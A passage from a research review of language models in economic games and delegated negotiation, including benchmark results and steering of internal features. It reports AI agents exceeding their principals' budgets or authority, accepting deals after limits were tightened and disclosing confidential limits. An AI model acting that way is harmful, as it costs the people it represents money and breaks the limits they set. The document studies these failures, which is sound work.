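Comparing the two games narrows the explanations a little. Somebody who cared only about money would accept 1 as a responder but give nothing as a dictator. GPT-4o accepted 1 and gave 50, so self-interest can't explain both answers. Neither can a strong dislike of unequal splits, which would lead the model to refuse 1. That leaves kindness, deference, and the possibility that the model answers each question separately. It may have learned that fair people split money in half and that rational responders accept anything, without distinguishing between these two kinds of advice.

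DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, offered 27.6 points and required at least 21.9 to accept an offer. Both numbers are close to those of ordinary people, so not all assistants accept almost any offer.

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish a partner. In this game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. It could then spend 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all 100 trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 90 and GPT-4o in only 13.

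Gemini and DeepSeek are willing to retaliate despite their low minimums. Refusing an offer of 10 in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer even more for each point the responder gives up, since the responder loses 10 and the proposer loses 90. The two models' willingness to retaliate counts against general deference as the reason they accept so little.

The charge is harder to dismiss for GPT-4o, which rarely punished a partner who had let it down. In another game, it paid to punish a player in 98 of 100 trials after that player had taken points from somebody else. This could mean that it punishes mistreatment of others but rarely of itself. However, the player in the second game had taken points, while the partner in the first had only failed to give any, and the model may have been reacting to that difference.

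Changing the payoff for refusing is a better way to separate calculation from habit. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) showed twelve open models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 out of 100, with twenty games at each offer. One version used the usual rules, and in the other a responder who refused got 40. A model that maximizes only its own payoff should accept every offer in the first version and refuse everything below 40 in the second. A model that accepts 30 in the second version gets 10 less than it would by refusing, so maximizing its payoff can't explain that choice.

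Only one of the twelve models put its threshold where the new payoffs required, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Two moved their thresholds partway, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three never showed a clear threshold. Another showed one only after the payoffs changed, but placed it where people usually do instead of at 40. Most of these models were therefore not working out which answer paid best, so a low minimum from one of them is poor evidence of calculation. It isn't proof of deference either, because a model that is confused about the rules would also fail.

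The fixed series also solved a problem that arises when a model plays both roles, which is that the responder sees only the offers that the same model tends to make. If these are all near 50, the responder never has to decide about a low one, and its refusal rate is almost no use for estimating its threshold.

Wording is a problem for minimum offers, as it was for gifts. GPT-4o always answered 1 in one experiment and averaged 10 in the other, but both are low, so the difference hardly matters. The difference matters more for DeepSeek-V3, because Li and Shirado found an average minimum of 10, while Wang and colleagues found that a later version of the model didn't accept lower offers than people did.

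Wang and colleagues also had the models choose from a list instead of naming any number, which significantly changed the answers in 11 of 20 comparisons across all their games. Some change was inevitable because the list for the ultimatum game went up in steps of 5, so a model that would have answered 1 had to pick a different number.

Bin Tareaf's experiments suggest that changing how a prompt presents information affects models' behaviour less than changing its content. Across five kinds of game, presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by using moral language or a different persona, altered it in 56 of 111. Still, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

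The models in these experiments are not the newest ones. Li and Shirado tested systems from 2024 and early 2025, and Bin Tareaf's twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Newer and larger assistants may give less or set higher minimums for what they accept, especially if they reason before they answer.

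## Whether assistant training causes the generosity

The models that split their money evenly had already been trained as assistants. Their generosity might come from that training or from pretraining, since ordinary text contains plenty of advice about sharing. Comparing different assistants can't separate the two sources, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

Comparisons between models have led to different conclusions. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, compared earlier and later GPT models and credited reinforcement learning from human feedback with the later model's better grasp of altruism. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, concluded that such training can't be the only source of cooperation. Jeong had copies of each model play each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both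 do better if both cooperate. Claude Sonnet, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B always cooperated, while Llama 3.1 8B reached mutual cooperation in only 52.8% of rounds. Each model played only ten matches, and Jeong had planned but not yet run a comparison of base and tuned versions of one model.

Cooperation in that game isn't clear evidence of generosity either. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.85. A selfish player would cooperate with a partner who never forgives a defection, because steady cooperation earns 3/0.15 = 20 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + 0.85/0.15, or about 10.7.

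### One model at three stages of training

Liu and colleagues ran the cleaner test by comparing the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of their seven open model families, which have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. ("Preference-trained" is a loose label for the mathematics model, DeepSeekMath.)

The models played seven games in which a player's own interest can conflict with the group's. In the donation game, for example, each of three players starts a round with 2 points and can give up points to benefit each of the other two. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds, five times at each of 84 payoff settings. Liu and colleagues instructed the models to maximise their long-run points, told them there was a 99% chance of another round and showed them up to the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. They also collected single decisions, with no history and no mention of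 a future.

Six of the games offer two choices, one of which counts as cooperation. With forty rounds visible, both tuned versions cooperated less than the base models on average in all six. The table gives average cooperation rates for five of them, at the payoffs that most favour cooperation:

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
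| Donation | Pay to benefit the other two players | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Public goods | Contribute to a pool that benefits everyone | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Common pool | Take less from a shared resource | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| Assurance | Join a project that fails if too few join | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

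The sixth is a trust game with an investor and two trustees. The fine-tuned models averaged below the base models in 66 of the 68 payoff settings across these six games, and the preference-trained models did so in 64.

The result was reversed in the seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, where the tuned models cooperated more than the base models. Two players each claim an amount. If the claims differ, both get the lower amount, but the lower claimant also receives a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. In one setting, two claims of 9 pay 9 each, while claims of 8 and 9 pay 9.7 and 6.3, so high claims are the cooperative ones. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, claims averaged 39.6 for base models, 67.2 after fine-tuning and 62.6 after preference training.

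These results count against the simple version of the deference explanation, in which training on people's approval makes a model give more. Most of the change also came before preference training. In the donation game, fine-tuning on example answers accounts for 38 of the 43 percentage points lost.

The results also don't show that tuned models bargain more skilfully, since their groups earned less. If a donation costs 0.6 points and gives each of the other two players 0.72, each player earns 2.84 points a round when everyone always donates and 2 when nobody does. At the average rates in the table, base models would earn 2.46 points a round, fine-tuned models 2.13 and preference-trained models 2.10.

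### Seven families that hardly resemble their average

The 54.3% figure for base models in the donation game suggests that they give about half the time. None of the seven does quite that, and most are nowhere near it:

| Family | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.7% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeekMath | 95.9% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 91.4% | 15.8% | 7.3% |
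| Zephyr | 47.1% | 31.6% | 19.0% |
| InternLM2 | 43.0% | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 1.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |

SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 account for about 91% of the total fall between the base and preference-trained versions. Without them, the average falls only from 23.3% to 16.3%.

In the public-goods game, some families moved in the opposite direction. At the same favourable payoffs, contribution rates rose between the base and preference-trained versions from 47.9% to 90.6% for Zephyr, from 16.8% to 50.7% for Nemotron-Cascade and from 36.9% to 54.4% for InternLM2. Differences between families account for about 91% of the variation in how fine-tuning changed contributions, and differences between payoff settings account for the rest. This fits the view that assistants share no general disposition, and it means that an average over seven families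 is unlikely to predict another family's behaviour well.

### Whether the base models were being kind

A base model can cooperate nearly all the time without being generous. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative option in at least about 99% of rounds in each of the five games in the first table, whatever the payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, it kept volunteering even when this reduced its payoff by 87.5% of the benefit, although a second or third volunteer helps nobody. Yet its claims in the traveler's dilemma averaged about 4 out of 100, close to the least cooperative claim possible.

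Always picking the first option could produce this pattern if the prompts listed cooperation first and claims in ascending order. Imitation could also produce it, since a model trained only to continue text might extend a long run of identical choices in its record.

The base models' weak response to incentives also suggests indifference. Liu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results to estimate how cooperation changed as the payoffs became less favourable to it. The base models' average cooperation rate fell by 2.9 percentage points in the public-goods game and didn't fall in the assurance game. After preference training, it fell by 10.5 and 12.0 percentage points, respectively. Training may therefore have made the models more responsive to the stakes, so that they sometimes kept their points.

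Olmo 3's base model did respond to the payoffs, though. It volunteered 83.4% of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff the least and 30.3% when it reduced its payoff the most. The rates for its preference-trained version were 45.2% and 29.8%, so training lowered volunteering by 38.2 percentage points in the first case but only 0.5 in the second.

Prompt format may also matter, because base models have had no training in answering questions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) normally ended the prompts in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* with the opening of a structured answer, and base models then put about 90% of their probability on valid choices. With a looser ending, they put less than 10% on valid choices. Liu and colleagues used a different format, in which the model gives a reason and then picks a label, but a base model's cooperation rate could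 still depend partly on how well it follows the format.

### How a long record lowers cooperation

A model with a low average over 200 rounds may still have started out cooperating and stopped after a partner defected. The partner then sees the withdrawal in the record and may defect in return, and cooperation is then hard to restore. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism.

A comparison of games with 2 visible rounds and games with 40 tested the effect of the record. Averaged over the six two-choice games, the longer record lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in base models, 8.1 after fine-tuning and 10.9 after preference training. Both tuned versions cooperated less with the longer record in all seven model families, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more. The extra history can't explain the whole 43-point gap in the donation game, although even two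 visible rounds are enough to start a cycle of retaliation.

In a separate public-goods test, Liu and colleagues told the tuned models that the current round was the last, so nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. Showing the models records of past behaviour still lowered average contributions by 15.7 points for the fine-tuned models and 12.0 for the preference-trained ones, though the effect varied widely between model families. With the records hidden, the tuned models contributed about half the time, whereas a player who cared only about money would contribute nothing in that round, with or without the records.

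### Single decisions

Default generosity is easier to see in a single decision, where the model has no earlier moves to react to and no later rounds to consider. For the seven families together, Liu and colleagues compare only the two tuned stages, fine-tuning and preference training, on these decisions. The table gives the cooperation rate after preference training minus the rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points, except for the traveler's dilemma, where it gives the difference in claims.

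| Game | Single decision | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common pool | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | +2.5 | −5.5 |

Preference training raised cooperation in four of the six two-choice games when they were played once, but lowered it in four when they were played for 200 rounds. If the seven model families are treated as a sample, the increase in the public-goods game is the only one-off change whose 95% interval excludes zero, running from about 2 to 15 points. The donation game, which is closest to simple giving, shows almost no change.

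This still leaves out the most important comparison, between an assistant and its base model. For single decisions, Liu and colleagues report it only for Nemotron-Cascade, which they followed through seven stages. Averaged over the six two-choice games, the base model cooperated in 57.8% of these decisions. The rate fell to 39.0% after fine-tuning, rose to 50.6% after training on human preferences, and reached 66.1% after reinforcement learning that rewarded following explicit instructions. After final training on mathematics, code and software repair, it was 60.4%, and the difference from the base model was within the noise.

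The measured effect of training in this family therefore depends on which stage is compared with the base model. The fine-tuned version was much less cooperative than the base model, but the finished model was about as cooperative. The largest gain in cooperation came from rewarding obedience to instructions rather than from rewarding answers that people preferred.

### Base and tuned models in bargaining

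The players in these games have no private price limits and exchange no offers, so a model's refusal to donate is weak evidence of how it would respond to a low bid for a car.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used bargaining games to test how well models predict people. They took 120 pairs of base and tuned models, put each model in the position of a human player, and compared the probability it gave each choice with what the person had done. In one game, players divided a sum of money through alternating offers, and in another they negotiated a price. Among the pairs that gave usable results, the base model predicted people better in 75 of 79 cases when dividing money and in 25 of 26 when negotiating a price. Giving both models the same plain prompt didn't remove the base models' advantage, so the chat format can't be the whole explanation.

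In the first round, however, the tuned models predicted people's behaviour better, by 61 pairs to 32 when dividing money and 39 to 33 in the price negotiations. The three researchers argue that training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of, and away from the retaliation and bluffing that develop over several rounds. This is consistent with an assistant making a fair opening offer, but it doesn't show that the assistant is too generous. In one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were also closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Their average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41, against 0.28 for base models.

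The scoring method also leaves out the most useful result here, which is whether tuned models accept too often. It uses correlation, which measures whether a model's probability of accepting rises and falls with people's choices, not whether that probability is too high overall. A tuned model could be 20 percentage points too likely to accept each offer and still get a perfect score.

### The features behind giving

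Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of giving inside one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a dictator game, the model gave away an average of 46.4% of its money under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish". The "generous" and "selfish" prompts were otherwise identical, so any difference in the model's internal activity between them had to come from that one word.

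That activity is a long list of numbers at each of the model's 32 layers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the activity as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They subtracted the activity under the selfish prompt from the activity under the generous prompt, then scored each feature by how far this difference pointed in its direction:

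score of feature *i* = (generous activity − selfish activity) · direction of feature *i*

They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money or the wording. They kept a feature only if it ranked highly in every pair and always pointed the same way. From these they chose the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all the features, most of them in the middle layers. Some promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", while others promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

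Because a feature can accompany giving without causing it, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Doing the same for 327 features more associated with quick judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive, cut giving by only 1.0 point, and for a random group of similar size, by 0.6. Features linked to emotion words had little effect.

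The researchers then combined the changes in both groups into one "steering vector" for each layer and added it to the model's activity under the neutral prompt:

new activity = old activity + α × steering vector

A positive α moved the model towards an even split, and a negative one moved it towards giving nothing. The same vector had similar effects in other games. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but this rose to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just raising or lowering every number.

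In the ultimatum game, steering towards generosity raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept. This counts against reading the default as deference, because a more deferential model should have settled for less. The vector seems closer to a preference for equal shares, which would make a negotiator both more generous and harder to exploit. The model's behaviour without steering also suggests that it isn't simply careless with money. It gave away nearly half in the dictator game but invested only about a sixth in the trust game, where it might have got some back.

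The experiment shows that these features help control giving in one assistant, but it doesn't show where they came from. Fine-tuning could have created them, or it could have changed how strongly a neutral prompt activates features that the base model already had. This assistant was built from Llama-3.1-8B, which is also the base model for the Tülu 3 family in *Coopshift*. In that study, the base model donated 91.4% of the time at the most favourable payoffs. Measuring and steering the same features in the base model and the assistant, using the same dictator game, would test the role of assistant training much more directly.

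## Whether models accept deals they should refuse

A model's generosity is a poor predictor of what it will accept. The same steering that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct offer more also made it demand more as a responder. To find out whether assistants accept bad deals, researchers need negotiations where they know which deals are bad.

### Three ways to accept too much

Suppose a seller's floor is 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. An agent selling on the principal's behalf could go wrong in three ways:

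- It sells at 55, which leaves the principal 5 worse off than no sale.
- It takes the buyer's opening offer of 65 straight away, although this buyer would have gone higher or another was about to offer more.
- It haggles for eight rounds and still sells at 70, which gives the principal a quarter of the surplus.

Each mistake takes different information to detect. A researcher needs only the seller's floor of 60 to show that 55 was a bad price. The researcher has to know what offers would have followed to show that the agent took 65 too early, and has to know the buyer's ceiling to show that 70 was a small share of the surplus. A line of code can prevent the first mistake by blocking every price below 60, but that check can't determine whether 65 or 70 was the best price available.

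### Deals beyond the principal's limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's prompt included a budget and an instruction to reject any price above it. For each of 50 products, the researchers tried five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost.

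At the lowest budget there is no bargaining zone, so every deal breaks at least one side's limit.

| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
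| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The small and old models at the top of the table broke their limits most often. The rest rarely sold at a loss, but several went over budget in 2% to 3% of cases, which is a high rate for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

The averages also don't show that models overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. Staying within the higher budgets is weak evidence of discipline, because a model would have had to pay more than the list price to exceed them. If the five budgets carry equal weight, Qwen2.5-7B overspent about 20% of the time at the three budgets below retail. As a seller, it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases when buyers had the lowest budget. Even o4-mini sometimes sold at a loss to these buyers, though it never did so to buyers with larger budgets.

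This could be deference, since these sellers conceded to buyers who said they couldn't pay more. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to weak numerical reasoning and failures to follow instructions. Their data don't show which explanation is right. They also used GPT-4o to judge from each conversation whether the buyer had accepted and at what price. A few misread conversations could account for a rate of 0.5%, but are unlikely to explain one of 12%.

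Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested a more complicated kind of limit with the SovereignNegotiation-Bench benchmark. Its agents negotiate refunds, rents, medical bills and second-hand sales for a simulated person. In one case, the agent may settle a $5,450 hospital bill for up to $2,650 on its own authority. It must ask the patient before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. In 30% of the situations, the person tightens the limit at the third turn. In 10% of the scenarios, no agreement fits the final limit, so the agent succeeds only if it makes no deal.

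The main score, faithful success, counts the scenarios in which the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking the person's limit, exceeding its own authority or revealing anything confidential. Seventeen open models, with up to 120 billion parameters, each played 1,435 scenarios, and their scores ranged from 6% to 75%. A careful rule-based program scored 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked.

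Agreeing to terms beyond the person's current limit was one of the rarer failures. Fifteen of the models did so in 1% to 6% of all scenarios. The exceptions were two very small models, Qwen3.5-2B at 13% and Qwen3.5-0.8B at 26%. Qwen3.5-0.8B reached a deal in only 35% of scenarios, so about three-quarters of its deals were worse than the person's limit.

For comparison, a program that accepted the first offer broke the limit in 99% of scenarios, so even the worst of these models was far from accepting everything. An acceptable agreement was possible in about 90% of the scenarios, but the models reached an agreement, good or bad, in only 29% to 82%. Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and a good result often required the agent to send the right document or ask for a supervisor.

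The benchmark counts correct refusals toward a model's score, but Liu doesn't report how often the models refused correctly in the no-deal scenarios. An agent that silently refused everything would score about 10%, and four of the 17 models scored only 6% to 8%. Three of those four revealed confidential information far more often than they accepted prices beyond the limit, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did the reverse.

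Models respected limits less reliably once the limits had changed. After the person tightened a limit, 15% of the agreements models reached fell outside the new limit, and most of these (13% of the total) would have satisfied the old one. The models may have lost track of the update. They may also have conceded a little under pressure, which would produce the same pattern because a small concession beyond the new limit would usually still satisfy the old one.

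A simple software check can prevent most of these breaches. When Liu added one that examined each binding step taken by Qwen3.5-9B, deals beyond the limit fell from 4% of scenarios to zero. But the model's average surplus share rose only from 0.13 to 0.16, because this kind of check doesn't make a model better at negotiating.

### Taking the first passable offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which assistants shop for consumers and other agents sell for competing businesses. They measured first-proposal bias by comparing how often assistants chose earlier and later proposals. Every model strongly favoured the earliest, which gave speed a 10-to-30-fold advantage over quality.

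That figure is about which business gets chosen, so it doesn't mean that customers paid 10 times too much. Suppose an assistant receives two equally good proposals. Without any bias, it would choose the earlier one half the time. If it chose the earlier one 95% of the time, arriving first would give a business a 19-fold advantage (0.95/0.05), but the customer would lose nothing. The bias costs the customer money when a better proposal arrives later and the assistant ignores it. It also gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

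A simpler explanation for this bias than deference is that the assistant stops looking once it finds a proposal that meets the request. A person might sensibly do the same when searching is tiring, but reading one more proposal takes a program very little computation. Deference doesn't explain the bias well, since a seller who merely answers first hasn't pressed the assistant to do anything.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar in haggling and called it early settlement. Although their prompt told buyers to get the lowest possible price, buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept an offer as soon as it fell within the budget. The average discount varied by up to nearly 9 percentage points across budgets.

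The budget limit itself may explain part of this gap. A buyer who can spend only the wholesale cost needs a large discount to stay within budget, so any deal within budget raises the average discount for that group. Comparing only buyers who can afford the retail price would be a better test, because having an extra 20% to spend gives a competent buyer no reason to pay more.

Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This happened to some degree with the Qwen models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but not with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini or o3. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked for the buyer's budget and, once the buyer revealed it, quoted a price close to that amount. The prompt had told buyers to keep their budget private unless they had to reveal it.

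These purchases were within budget, so a count of budget breaches doesn't include them. But a principal's reservation value, the most it makes sense for them to pay, can be lower than their budget. Someone with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop can presumably buy it elsewhere for $1,000, so an agent that pays $1,100 has accepted a deal it should have refused.

### A counterpart with known limits

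In TERMS-Bench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, each model bargains with a program whose private limit and rules the researchers know.

Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, 600 of which had no bargaining zone. Each model was the buyer in half of the negotiations and the seller in the rest, and it made the opening offer in half. Twelve of the models ran at their highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4o-mini had none. GPT-5.2 turned the program's moves into ordinary messages but couldn't change its prices or decisions.

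Besides its limit, the program has a level of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts an offer worse than its limit. It is more likely to accept an offer within the limit if the price is good, if it is in a hurry or if the deadline is close. Otherwise it usually makes a new offer by moving part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise

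If a selling program has a limit of 60, its last offer was 90, and λ is 0.2, its next two offers will be about 84 and 79. If the noise pushes a price past the limit, the program resets it to the limit.

The program also lowers λ when the model has just made a large concession, so it concedes less in response. Real negotiators sometimes do this, but they sometimes return the concession. A model that makes large concessions may therefore do worse against this program than against an opponent that returns them.

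The table shows each model's results in the 1,200 feasible negotiations, with three simple programs for comparison. With each offer, these programs moved a fixed percentage of the remaining distance towards their own limit. The last column compares each agent with a reference strategy that the researchers computed from the counterpart's rules.

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Average surplus share | Share of reference result |
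|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 0.640 | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.618 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.604 | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.597 | 66.7% |
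| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 22.2% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 42.7% |
| Program conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.290 | 33.3% |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 | 31.3% |

Among the twelve models that closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, average surplus shares ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. With a surplus of 40 to divide, Claude Opus 4.6 would earn about 28 per negotiation and Doubao about 21.

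The simple programs show that conceding very little isn't enough to earn a large share. The one that conceded only 1% at a time closed fewer deals than the one that conceded 30%, and it kept less of the surplus in the deals it did close (0.296 compared with 0.387).

In Liu's test, Gemma-4-31B reached agreement in 78% of scenarios and went beyond the person's limit in 1%. In TERMS-Bench, the same model closed 99.8% of feasible deals and made no losing ones. Liu had switched off the model's extended reasoning, and the tasks were different, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. But it suggests that near-universal agreement depends partly on the test.

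### Why zero bad deals proves little about leaving

In the 600 no-deal negotiations, 12 of the 13 models made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. The rules made a bad deal difficult to reach, so this result is weaker evidence against over-acceptance than it seems.

Suppose a model is buying with a ceiling of 50, and the selling program has a floor of 60. The program will never ask for or accept less than 60, so the model can only reach a deal by paying at least 10 more than its ceiling. The model's input repeats this ceiling in every round and, when there is an offer to consider, states the model's payoff from accepting it, which here would be −10 or worse. To get a perfect score, the model only has to avoid accepting offers with a negative stated payoff. The three simple programs also made no bad deals.

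Bad deals are easier to reach when both negotiators are language models. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a seller with a cost of 100 might drop its price to 78 for a buyer with a budget of 80. The buyer would stay within its budget, but the two should not have made a deal, because the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget. The scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench can't make this kind of mistake, so the benchmark's result doesn't show that two language models would correctly fail to agree.

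A model can break its limit without making a bad deal. Suppose a buyer with a ceiling of 50 offers 55 to a seller whose minimum is 60. The buyer has exceeded its limit, but the seller refuses and the negotiation ends without a deal, so it counts as a success on this measure. Zhang and colleagues found breaches of this sort by GLM-5.1, which made no bad deals. Their wider count of serious errors also includes invalid actions and prices outside the permitted range. GLM-5.1 made at least one such error in 1.33% of its negotiations, or about 24 of the 1,800, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 2.06%.

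A model can also get a perfect score without ever leaving, because the counterpart can walk away or the rounds can run out. From about halfway through, the program may leave if the model's latest offer is worse than its limit. The probability that it leaves in a given round is

σ(−4.5 + 30 × shortfall + 1.5 × time)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. "Shortfall" is how far the offer falls short of the program's limit, as a fraction of the permitted price range, and "time" rises from 0 at the halfway point to 1 in the last round. If a model repeats an offer that falls 10% of the range short, the chance that the program leaves is 18% in round 5 and 50% in round 10. Over those six rounds, the program has about a 92% chance of leaving. With a shortfall of 5%, the chance is about 49%, and otherwise time runs out.

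Zhang and colleagues found that the models differed in how many no-deal negotiations they ended themselves, and that this exit rate was independent of how often they broke their limits. Almost none of these negotiations ended in a deal, so models with lower exit rates must have had more talks end because the counterpart left or time ran out. The twelve perfect scores are therefore evidence that those models obey their limits, but not that they know when to leave.

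Staying can still be reasonable, because a model can't be sure early on that there is no bargaining zone, and if it leaves too soon it may miss a real deal. In the main test, waiting also carried no penalty. Staying is harder to defend once the other side has named its final price. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers kept asking for a discount after this point until they hit the 30-round maximum, and Qwen2.5-7B did so especially often when its budget was low.

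TERMS-Bench also makes bad deals easier to refuse by giving each model its limit as a single number. Zhang and colleagues ran another test in which a merchant's profit depended on the price, resale value, delivery cost, fixed overhead and number of items. GPT-4o-mini had made no losing deals in the main test, but here it lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. It also walked away from 66% of the scenarios, so it was both too cautious and too ready to accept a loss, a combination that a general tendency to agree cannot explain.

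### Settling for a small share

No agent should expect to capture the whole bargaining zone without knowing the other side's limit, so the reference strategy in TERMS-Bench is a fairer standard. It doesn't know the limit either, but it calculates the best move from the counterpart's rules and the probability of each limit. The two best models earned about 77% and 76% as much as this strategy, and Doubao earned 57%. A better-informed negotiator could therefore have earned more than even the best models, although no real negotiator would know the other side's rules so exactly.

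To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave some models extra information. In one version, the model received the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, based on the negotiation so far. In another, it received the true values. The table shows how much of the gap to the reference strategy each step closed.

| Model | Correct probabilities | True values instead of probabilities | Gap left over |
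|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | About 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

When Claude Opus 4.7 was given the counterpart's true limit, it earned more than the reference strategy, which didn't have that information. Grok 4.20 roughly matched the strategy. If these models had conceded mainly out of agreeableness, the limit should have helped them less, because the counterpart was just as demanding as before. Their smaller shares without that information seem to come mostly from uncertainty about how far they could push.

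GPT-4o-mini had a different problem. It had accurate information about what the counterpart would accept but couldn't use it to get a better price. Better estimates of the counterpart didn't help much elsewhere either. Grok 4.20 estimated the counterpart's private characteristics more accurately than any other model but ranked only ninth for surplus.

Narrow bargaining zones, time pressure and tough counterparts reduced every model's share of the surplus. Each model's share was 27% to 58% lower in the hardest fifth of feasible negotiations than in the easiest fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.45, and from first place to fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was fifth overall, had the highest share in the hardest group, at 0.51. A model's average share therefore depends heavily on how many easy negotiations the test contains.

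Models can also end up with a small share by revealing the person's limit. In Liu's benchmark, the 17 models told the other side the limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios, and all but one revealed it more often than they broke it. The scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount and refused to improve the offer. When the careful rule-based program added one sentence stating its limit, its average surplus share dropped from 0.70 to zero.

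Liu also added a sentence revealing the model's limit to the first messages of two language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. In negotiations where the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and hadn't revealed its limit on its own, its share of the surplus fell by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Liu notes that real language-model opponents often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so the loss would usually be smaller. But a model that says "my client can't go below $145" can lose nearly all of the surplus without violating its limit.

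A weaker model can also earn much less as a seller. Zhu and colleagues compared prices in the 39 cases where every pairing they examined reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 paid an average of $1,423,090 when it bought from another copy of itself, but $1,221,980 when it bought from GPT-3.5. (The products include houses, which raise the averages.) GPT-3.5 received 14% less as the seller, and its profit fell by more than 14% because the costs stayed the same. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, it paid only 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had.

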